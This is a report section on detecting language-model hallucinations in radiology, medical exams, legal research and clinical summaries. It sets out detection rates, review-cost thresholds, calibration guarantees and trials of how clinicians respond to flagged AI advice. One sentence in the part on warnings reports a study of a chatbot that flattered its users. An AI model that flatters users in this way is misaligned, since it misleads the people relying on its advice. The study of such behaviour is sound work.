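Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026) published enough figures to calculate both rates in *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*. They put 706 questions about radiology images to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Of these, 500 came from a public test and 206 asked for the diagnosis in a clinical case. Each model answered every question 15 times at temperature 1 and once at temperature 0.1. A medical student trained by two senior radiologists marked the low-temperature answers and referred uncertain cases to them.

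The researchers computed discrete semantic entropy with base-10 logarithms and rejected answers above a cut-off of 0.6 or 0.3. The rates below come from the subtotals for the two sets of questions, because two of the paper's combined accuracies don't match them. For GPT-4.1 at the 0.3 cut-off, for example, the paper gives an accuracy of 63.8% on the remaining answers, but the subtotals give 68.3%.

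| Model | Cut-off | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Share of passed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.6 | 50% | 10% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 0.3 | 77% | 30% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.6 | 22% | 2% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.3 | 50% | 12% | 32% |

GPT-4.1's answers varied less, so the same cut-off caught fewer of its errors. If a hospital had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 and kept the cut-off at 0.3, its detection rate would have fallen from 77% to 50%. Even the stricter cut-off is lenient, since it passes an answer that nine samples give when six others agree on a different one (an entropy of 0.29).

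The combined rates also hide large differences between types of question. The public test had 125 questions of each type, and these are the rates at the 0.3 cut-off:

| Question about | GPT-4o: detection, false alarms | GPT-4.1: detection, false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Type of scan | 22%, 6% | 19%, 6% |
| Imaging plane | 39%, 7% | 13%, 4% |
| Organ | 55%, 33% | 25%, 9% |
| Abnormality | 94%, 76% | 74%, 81% |

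Both models got more than 85% of the abnormality questions wrong and gave varied answers to them, which accounts for much of the detector's apparent success. On these questions, the detector flagged a larger share of GPT-4.1's correct answers than of its wrong ones, although only 16 answers were correct. Of the 31 abnormality answers from GPT-4.1 that passed, 28 were wrong. On the 206 clinical cases, 126 of its diagnoses passed, and 69 of those were wrong. Wienholt and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept and don't consider the cut-offs ready for clinical use.

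### Medical exams and clinical summaries

Results on exam questions are closer to those on trivia. In *Measuring large language model uncertainty in women's health using semantic entropy*, Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o each of 1,670 questions from British specialist exams in obstetrics and gynaecology ten times. The questions came from a private collection, so they are unlikely to have been in the model's training data. A language model compared GPT-4o's answers with the official ones and judged about half of them correct. Semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.62 for perplexity.

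Three specialists also marked the answers to 105 randomly chosen questions, and semantic entropy scored 0.97 on these. That figure looks too good to rely on. A preprint of the study, *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women's Health using Semantic Entropy* (2025), breaks down the specialists' marks, and its percentages imply that all ten answers fell into one group on 21 of the questions. The specialists accepted 19 of those 21 when they marked the largest group, but only 12 when they marked the single answer with the lowest perplexity.

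If the ten answers had meant the same thing, the two counts should have matched. The software probably merged answers that differed, since the specialists found its grouping fully correct on only 30% of the questions. A hospital that displayed the lowest-perplexity answer would have passed nine wrong answers out of 21 instead of two. A rule that flags any disagreement would also have sent the other 84 questions to a doctor.

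Token probabilities did better on medical licensing exams. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, GPT-4o answered nearly 90% of the US questions correctly, and the probability of its answer predicted whether it was correct with an AUROC of 0.87. Licensing exams are mostly multiple-choice, so a single token can give the answer. Perplexity averages over every token of an answer, including those that only affect its wording, and it did worse in this study too. On Llama 3.1 70B, its AUROC was 0.77, compared with 0.84 for the token probability.

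A more accurate model doesn't necessarily make its errors easier to detect. *Mind the Gap* (2025) tested semantic entropy on GPT-4.1 and two smaller OpenAI models across medical specialties. The models answered accurately, and their scores were well calibrated, meaning that confidence roughly matched the share of correct answers. But the scores separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, sometimes less well than on smaller open models. Results varied by specialty and were consistently weak in speech and language pathology.

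Clinical summaries are longer than exam answers and can contain more errors. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of discharge summaries that GPT-4 wrote for 100 emergency visits. The study found hallucinations, such as follow-up appointments that nobody had arranged, in 42% of the summaries and clinically relevant omissions in 47%. These figures measure the errors of GPT-4, now an old model, not how well a detector finds them. A detector that checks the claims in a summary would also miss the omissions.

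### Legal answers that contradict each other

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) used self-contradiction to estimate how often models get US case law wrong. They sampled 5,000 cases from each of three levels of federal court and questioned GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 about them. For questions with no answer in a database, such as what legal principle a case established (its central holding), they drew two answers at temperature 1 and had GPT-4 judge whether the answers contradicted each other. They found GPT-4's judgements about as reliable as those of human readers.

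The two answers conflicted on at least 59% of questions about the core legal issue and 63% of those about the central holding. In a similar test of GPT-3.5 on general questions, cited in the paper for comparison, contradictions appeared 14.3% of the time.

Dahl and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound on the hallucination rate, which is correct if the rate means the share of questions that drew at least one wrong answer. The share of individual answers that were wrong could be as low as half that, or about 30%, because a contradiction can involve one wrong answer and one right one. It could also be much higher, because two answers can agree and both be wrong. For example, when the researchers asked what happened after a Supreme Court decision, GPT-4 tended to reply that the litigation ended there. The Court often sends cases back to lower courts, but a consistency check misses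 this error when the model repeats it.

"Large Legal Fictions" doesn't show whether self-contradiction can expose invented cases, because its main tests used only real ones. Asking the models it tested directly whether a case exists would help little, since they tended to say yes about any case. Asking for details in separate sessions and comparing the answers might work better, as Agrawal and colleagues did when they asked models who wrote academic papers. But Llama 2 named Justice Joseph Story as the author of far too many Supreme Court opinions, so it could attribute an invented case to him in every session, and the answers would agree.

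A false assumption in the question can also make wrong answers agree. The researchers asked what year the Supreme Court overruled cases that it had never overruled, and most of the models often gave a year. Because repeated sampling uses the same assumption in every prompt, all the answers may contain it, even if they give different years. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) warns that people without a lawyer are especially likely to ask questions based on legal misconceptions.

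The four models in *Large Legal Fictions* are now several generations old, so its error rates are out of date. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* says that models have improved greatly since then, but that hallucinations appeared in filings by prominent law firms as recently as April 2026.

### Checking a claim against a court's opinion

Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, tested a task closer to a law clerk's work, in which the model receives a court opinion and a claim about it. They had a language model write 3,396 short claims about 85 recent decisions of the New York Court of Appeals, in the style of the explanations that lawyers put in brackets after a citation. Each claim's label came from the instructions used to write it. A quarter of the claims were labelled as supported by the opinion, half as contradicted by it, and a quarter as mentioning something it didn't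 contain.

Seven models then judged the claims. In the table, a model catches a bad claim if it gives any verdict other than "supported".

| Model | Contradicted claims caught | Claims missing from the opinion caught | Supported claims wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 96% | 0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 99% | 90% | 1% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 98% | 92% | 1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97% | 87% | 1% |
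| gpt-oss-120b | 93% | 87% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91% | 88% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% | 51% | 11% |

These are the best detection rates on professional material in this section, and the supplied text probably explains much of the difference. The models had the most trouble with claims that brought in an earlier case the opinion never cites. On average, they judged 72% of these correctly, but Llama judged only 24% correctly. They also had some trouble with claims that attributed the majority's ruling to a dissenting judge, or the reverse, judging 86% of them correctly.

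The researchers planted the errors by altering true claims, so the models may do worse on naturally occurring ones. Gemini 3 Flash may have had an advantage because the researchers also used it to extract the real lawyers' explanations that served as examples for the new claims. Still, the models' mistakes overlapped little. At least three models misjudged 290 of the claims, but all seven misjudged only eight, which suggests that a second model would catch many of the first one's mistakes.

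A commercial research tool's task is harder because the tool must find the right opinion before it can check anything. Dahl and colleagues caution that such tools depend on the quality of their search and that a database can contain conflicting documents. An office choosing a tool therefore needs an independent test of the whole product. Demir and Canbaz cite one from 2024, *Hallucination-Free?* by Magesh and colleagues, but an office buying a tool today needs a test of the current version.

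### Why the results differ from trivia

Semantic entropy scored 0.76 on obstetrics questions, which is between its two trivia scores on Llama 3.1 8B (0.71 and 0.83), so professional subject matter alone doesn't make the method fail. However, several features of professional work do make the method less reliable.

Models make more errors on rare subjects, but those errors aren't always harder to detect. Dahl and colleagues found more hallucinations about lower courts and less prominent Supreme Court cases. Detection becomes harder when the model defaults to a familiar answer, such as "colon" or Justice Story, instead of varying its guesses.

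Wrong answers are also harder to detect when they differ only slightly from the correct one. *MedHallu* (2025) generated 50 candidate wrong answers to each medical question, and those that reliably fooled the detectors were closer in meaning to the correct answer than the others.

Longer answers are harder to score. In the obstetrics study, semantic entropy reached 0.88 on answers of fewer than 15 characters and 0.73 on those of more than 60. The first figure is uncertain, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 1.00. GPT-4o got 88% of the short answers right, compared with 36% of the long ones, so the longer answers may belong to harder questions.

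When a model answers questions about an image, every sample starts from the same picture, so the model can misread it the same way each time. VASE is meant to avoid this by altering the image slightly and sampling again. On endoscopy images, however, it did no better than ordinary semantic entropy.

The labels are also open to dispute. On the 21 obstetrics questions where all the answers fell into one group, the specialists accepted 57% of the lowest-perplexity answers, while the language model accepted 86%. In the legal test, one claim described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The opinion gives only the number of the relevant section of New York's traffic law. Demir and Canbaz concede that the description is legally accurate, but they count the claim as unsupported because the opinion doesn't contain it. A lawyer who knows the statute might well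 accept the claim, but a detector that accepted it would get a lower score.

### Stored cases and live use

All the detector tests in this section used stored questions, images or court opinions. None measured whether a flag changed a doctor's or judge's decision or prevented harm. The radiology test was also easier than real practice, because people had already picked the most informative slice from each three-dimensional scan. Wienholt and colleagues call for studies in working clinics. They estimate that their check would take about six seconds and cost $0.72 per question, so speed and price are unlikely to be the main obstacles.

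Court records show some consequences of errors that nobody caught in time. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains the main database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. On 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the US, according to Vaquill, a vendor that downloaded the list two days later. The count had tripled in just over nine months, from 712 in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It had passed 1,300 by April, according to heise online's *AI hallucinations in court*.

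Charlotin includes a case if a court or tribunal found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. Most cases involve invented citations, but he also counts other kinds of AI-generated argument and, as an exception, includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The entries seem fairly accurate. A review published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society examined 117 US entries listed as involving lawyers or paralegals and removed only three, two of them miscoded and one a duplicate.

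The database can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings rely on AI or how many invented citations go unnoticed.

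## Setting the threshold and passing the result to the decision-maker

A detector gives each answer a score, and an office must decide which scores need human review. The decision depends on how much time a review takes, how much harm an error would do if it got through, and how often reviewers catch the errors in the answers they check.

### When a review is worth its cost

Let r be the cost of reviewing one answer, m the cost of a missed error, and q the share of errors that a reviewer catches. If an answer has a probability p of being wrong, releasing it without review costs p × m on average. Reviewing it costs r, plus p × (1 − q) × m for the errors that the reviewer misses. Review is the cheaper choice when

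r + p × (1 − q) × m < p × m

which simplifies to p > r / (q × m).

Suppose a review costs $20, which is about 11 minutes of an expert's time at $110 an hour, and a missed error costs $2,000. If reviewers catch every error, the office should review any answer with more than a 1% chance of being wrong. If they catch only half, each review prevents half as much harm on average, so the cut-off rises to 2%.

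In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, the detector passed 750, and 4% of those were wrong. That error rate is above both cut-offs, so reviewing the passed answers still saves money on average. If reviewers catch half the errors, a $20 review prevents an average loss of $40 for a passed answer and $280 for a flagged one, which has a 28% chance of being wrong. The office should therefore review every answer and use the detector only to decide which ones to review first.

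With the same reviewers, releasing the passed answers unread would make sense if a missed error cost less than $1,000, or if the model made only 20 errors in 1,000 answers, because then only 0.8% of the passed answers would be wrong.

A wrong dose can do far more harm than a wrong ward number in the same document, so an office may need a separate cut-off for each kind of claim. Reviewers also sometimes change a correct answer to a wrong one. If they do that to one correct answer in 200, it adds nearly $10 to the cost of each review and raises the 2% cut-off to about 3%.

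### Turning a score into a probability

The rule needs a probability, and a semantic entropy of 0.8 nats isn't one. Converting scores into probabilities is called calibration. The simplest way is to take answers that people have already marked right or wrong, group them into bands by score, and calculate the share of wrong answers in each band. These invented figures match the 1,000-answer example, with a flag for every score above 0.5.

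| Agreement score (nats) | Answers | Wrong | Probability of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 15 | 3% |
| Above 0, up to 0.5 | 250 | 15 | 6% |
| Above 0.5, up to 1 | 150 | 30 | 20% |
| Above 1 | 100 | 40 | 40% |

A new answer with a score of 0.8 gets a probability of 20%. Fitting a smooth curve through the bands would avoid sudden jumps at their edges.

Of the 500 answers with complete agreement, 15 are repeated errors, so even this group's error rate of 3% is above the 2% cut-off. No threshold on this score can separate those 15 from the other 485.

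The estimates are also rough. With 15 errors in 500 answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.8% to 4.9%. To be 95% confident that a band's error rate is below 1%, an office would have to mark 299 answers from it and find no errors.

A calibrated score isn't necessarily useful. A detector that gave all 1,000 answers a probability of 10% would be perfectly calibrated, but an office couldn't use it to decide which answers to review first.

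### Thresholds with a guaranteed error rate

A threshold that worked on one set of marked answers may do worse on the next. Some methods therefore build in a safety margin and guarantee an upper limit on a chosen error rate.

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a method for limiting the share of released answers that are wrong. For each threshold, the method uses the error rate among the calibration answers that pass to compute an upper confidence bound, which the true error rate is unlikely to exceed. It then picks the loosest threshold whose bound meets the target.

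Suppose an office has 1,000 calibration answers and a target error rate of at most 3%. A loose threshold passes 600 answers, 12 of which are wrong. The measured error rate is 2%, but the upper 95% bound is about 3.2%, so this threshold misses the target. A stricter threshold passes 400 answers, four of which are wrong, and its upper bound of about 2.3% meets the target. The stricter threshold reduces coverage, the share of questions that get an answer, from 60% to 40%. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) argues that a fair comparison between methods must hold coverage fixed, since any system can lower its error rate by answering fewer questions.

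Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, applied a related method, conformal risk control, to medical summaries written by Llama 3.3 70B. A judge model, GPT-5-mini, rated every sentence five times as supported (1), partly supported (0.5) or unsupported (0). The software flagged a sentence if its average rating was at or below a threshold. A summary counted as a failure if it contained even one hallucinated sentence without a flag. The method picks the lowest threshold that satisfies

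n/(n + 1) × F + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of calibration summaries, F the share of them that fail, and α the target. The second term counts the next, unseen summary as a failure, which provides the safety margin. With 350 calibration summaries and a target of 15%, at most 51 may fail. A target of 1% would require at least 99 calibration summaries and no failures among them.

The table gives results for the 15% target, averaged over 100 random divisions of the data into calibration and test sets.

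| Material summarised | Summaries with an unflagged hallucination | Sentences flagged | Hallucinated sentences caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor–patient conversations | 12.2% | 13.7% | 87.5% |
| Hospital stays | 12.5% | 13.5% | 85.7% |
| Radiology findings | 5.7% | 24.4% | 82.9% |
| Full records at discharge | 12.8% | 22.6% | 94.9% |
| Biomedical articles | 6.8% | 7.7% | 86.2% |

All five averages met the target. The discharge summaries had the highest detection rate, but they also had the most failures because they were long. They averaged about 36 sentences, three of them hallucinated, so a detection rate of 95% still left an unflagged hallucination in about one summary in eight.

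Without calibration, the default threshold of 0.5 missed the 15% target in five of seven tests. But the guarantee limits only the errors, and the amount of review depends on the detector. To meet the same target, an entailment model had to flag between 40% and 74% of sentences. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, had to flag every sentence in both collections where Bedi and colleagues tried it, and even a useless detector can meet any target by flagging everything.

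The multiple-testing method from the section on measurement limits the false alarm rate instead. In tests by Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, it caught 82% to 91% of the errors on trivia questions and 57% to 71% on questions from conversations, with about 10% false alarms. Combining several scores made the results steadier. On Llama 2's answers, a word-overlap score alone caught 66% of errors in conversations but only 30% in trivia, while the combination caught 71% in conversations and 86% in trivia. The researchers chose the cut-offs by experiment, and their 1,000 calibration questions were too few for the formal guarantee. These figures therefore measure how well the combination detects errors but don't test the guarantee.

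### What the guarantee leaves open

All these guarantees assume that new cases and calibration cases are exchangeable, as if they had been shuffled together and dealt out at random. When Bedi and colleagues set the threshold on short discharge summaries and applied it to long ones, 17.5% of the long summaries had an unflagged hallucination, above the 15% target. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) also sets thresholds on held-out data, but explicitly claims no guarantee for questions that differ from that data.

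Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only an average over many cases. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that it gives no certainty about any single answer. It also doesn't limit the error rate within a particular group of cases. Suppose 1,000 released answers include 900 about common conditions, with nine errors, and 100 about rare ones, with 21 errors. The overall error rate is 3%, as the office intended, but the rate for rare conditions is 21%. An office can calibrate each group separately if it has enough marked cases for each.

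The guarantee also depends on who marked the calibration cases. In *CARE* it was GPT-5, so the 15% limit applies to what GPT-5 labels a hallucination. When two clinicians separately marked 46 documents, the software had flagged 88% of the sentences they considered hallucinated. This is reassuring, but most of those documents had also been used for calibration. In a simulation where the calibration labels contained the same mistakes as the judge's ratings, the failure rate on discharge summaries rose to 27%. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini come from the same family, so they may well share some mistakes.

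### What to do with a flagged answer

An office can withhold a flagged answer, ask the model again with sources, mark the doubtful claim, or send the answer to an expert.

| Option | Direct cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold it | Somebody does the work by hand | The office loses correct answers too, 180 of the 250 flagged ones in the 1,000-answer example |
| Ask again with sources | Another answer, plus searches at 2.5 cents each in the earlier estimate | The search returns the wrong passage |
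| Mark the doubtful claim | $0.003 to $0.87 per document in *CARE*, plus the reader's time | The reader trusts everything without a mark |
| Send it to an expert | About $20 for 11 minutes | The expert misses the error |

Withholding works poorly for long documents because one doubtful sentence blocks the rest. Bedi and colleagues compared flagging sentences with withholding whole summaries, using the same 15% target. Withholding rejected between 28% and 84% of summaries, many of which contained no hallucination. Withholding makes more sense for short answers, especially when the file doesn't contain the information, since an expert couldn't find it there either.

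Asking again is worth trying when a reliable source exists, such as a medicines register. The new answer needs the same screening as the old one.

Marking suits drafts that somebody will edit anyway. *CARE* also marks important sentences in the source that the summary left out, which can mean a lot of reading. To leave fewer than 15% of these sentences unmarked on average, it marked 26% of the sentences in radiology findings and 72% of those in biomedical articles.

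Expert time is best spent on answers that are likely to be wrong and would have serious consequences if they were. An expert who receives only the flag has to search for the problem, so the office should also pass on the reason for the flag, such as "three of ten samples named a different drug", and the relevant passage from the source.

### How often reviewers catch a wrong answer

The cost rule assumes that a reviewer catches half the errors. Experiments with doctors suggest that this isn't too pessimistic for a trained professional.

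*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

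Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a plausible range of 8 to 20. If the whole loss came from the three flawed cases, scores on those cases fell by an average of about 28 points.

Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. A real product might be wrong less often,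 and radiologists might then behave differently.

The researchers planted the errors in both experiments, whereas Bedi and colleagues studied hallucinations that a model had produced, in 75 reviews by three clinicians. The clinicians removed or rewrote 47% of the hallucinated sentences when no flags were shown and 56% when flags were shown. But they edited 51% of the flagged hallucinations and 58% of the unflagged ones, so the flags don't explain the improvement. One clinician rewrote most summaries from scratch, which would remove errors whether or not they were flagged.

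The marks for omissions seem to have helped more. Clinicians found 50% of the important omissions working alone and 79% together with the software, in the same 11 minutes. Much of that gain comes from counting every omission the software marked, whether or not the clinician acted on it. The share that clinicians found themselves rose from 50% to 60%, which could be chance. The three clinicians also co-wrote the paper.

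### Warnings, ratings and explanations

The easiest way to alert a reader is a standing notice that AI can make mistakes, but this also seems to be the least effective. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed experiments on how people use AI advice and found the weakest and most mixed results for general warnings. In one experiment, medical students followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice about as often with the notice as without it.

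In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), participants rated how much a disclaimer had influenced them. The average rating was 3.11 among those who saw a banner at the top of an AI answer and 3.12 among those who saw no disclaimer. Some participants took disclaimers as a sign of honesty and trusted the information more. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), explicit labels on a chatbot that flattered its users slightly lowered their trust in it but had little effect on whether they followed its advice.

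A notice may not protect the office legally either. Blanchard and colleagues cite a case in which Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer misleading information. A tribunal held the airline responsible, although the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

Warnings about a particular answer look more promising. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such a warning with 72 AI-trained physicians in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The physicians evaluated six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained serious planted errors in three cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. The rating averaged the ratings of three language models from different families. Physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage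 points higher than those who did not, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

This is the best evidence here that passing on a detector's result helps professionals, but the benefit could be small. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the case ratings together, so the gain can't be credited to either alone. The rating models may also detect planted errors more easily than natural ones, because they might make the same natural errors themselves.

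Explanations of a model's answer can help or harm the decision-maker. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases with different kinds of explanation from a model. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports that step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. Blanchard and colleagues found that explanations alone can increase reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies reduce reliance on incorrect ones. They suggest that sources help by making answers easier to check. This fits *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, which reports that people defer to software more when its output is harder to check.

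An office that has run a coherence check already has a list of inconsistencies to show the decision-maker. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, and it suggests using software to find and highlight such contradictions. A note such as "Asked for her university, the model answered Uppsala, but it named a supervisor who taught only at Lund" gives an official something to look up, unlike a score of 0.8.

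### Answers without a flag

Flagging some answers may make readers less careful with the rest. Research on misinformation has found such an "implied truth effect", in which people who see warning labels on some content trust unlabelled content more because they assume it has passed a fact check, according to *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025). *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for highlighting uncertain passages, warns of the same risk, especially for errors that the model repeats in every sample.

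There is little evidence on whether professionals neglect unflagged hallucinations. The three clinicians in *CARE* showed no sign of this, editing unflagged hallucinations at least as often as flagged ones, but three people are too few to settle the question. In the trial with the traffic light, the higher overall score doesn't show how carefully physicians checked advice with a green light.

Suppose 1,000 answers contain 100 errors, and reviewers catch half of them without flags. Suppose that with flags, they catch 70% of the flagged errors but only 20% of the unflagged ones.

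| Detector | Flagged errors caught | Unflagged errors caught | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50 of 100 | 50 |
| Flags 70 errors | 49 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 55 |
| Flags 48 errors | 34 of 48 | 10 of 52 | 44 |

The bottom row uses the detection rate from the earlier example in which the model repeats 60 of its 100 errors. In that case the office would catch more errors without the detector. The 70% and 20% figures are invented, so an office should measure its own reviewers before assuming that flags help.

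The display can reduce the risk. *SpanUQ* recommends avoiding any design that implies someone has verified the unmarked text. That rules out a green tick for an answer that has only passed an agreement check. A label such as "not checked against a source" is more accurate. Adding the measured error rate among passed answers ("about 1 in 25 is wrong") gives the reader a reason to keep checking.

### Monitoring after launch

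Flagged answers are reviewed, so the office will learn how many were wrong. It will learn much less about the answers that passed unless it audits a random sample of them. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot in which 31 physicians used AI to draft 7,545 clinic notes and evaluated 356 of them (4.7%) for hallucinations, omissions and other faults. They also rated how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it. Such ratings can help an office estimate the harm from a missed error when it applies the cost rule.

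If an office audits 200 passed answers and finds eight errors, the measured rate is 4%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 2% and 8%. Pooling several months of audits narrows the range, as long as the model and the questions stay the same. The auditors should check each answer against a source, because in a quick reading they would miss the same errors as earlier reviewers.

Changing the model requires a new calibration. When Bedi and colleagues replaced Llama 3.3 70B with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini or Gemini 2.5 Pro and recalibrated, the failure rate stayed below the 15% target. But the share of sentences flagged rose from about 14% to between 37% and 62%, so a hospital that switched could have several times as much to review. A supplier may also update a model without notice. Asking the model the same questions every week and comparing the answers and scores with earlier ones can reveal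 such a change.

The questions can change too, for instance when a new law brings a different kind of application. The share of answers flagged is easy to track and can give early warning of this. If a detector normally flags 25% of answers, chance alone will usually keep the count between about 223 and 277 in 1,000, so a count outside that range is a reason to look for what has changed. But errors may increase without changing the share flagged, because new questions may lead the model to repeat errors that the detector can't flag. The office should therefore also track the subjects and lengths of its documents, and audit new kinds of case more heavily at first.

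Reviewers also change, and may start to dismiss flags without looking at them. Recording whether they accept, correct or ignore each flag would show this, but the clinician study in *CARE* did not record these responses. An office can also give reviewers test cases with known errors, much as the trials did, measure the share they catch, and then update the cut-off in the cost rule.
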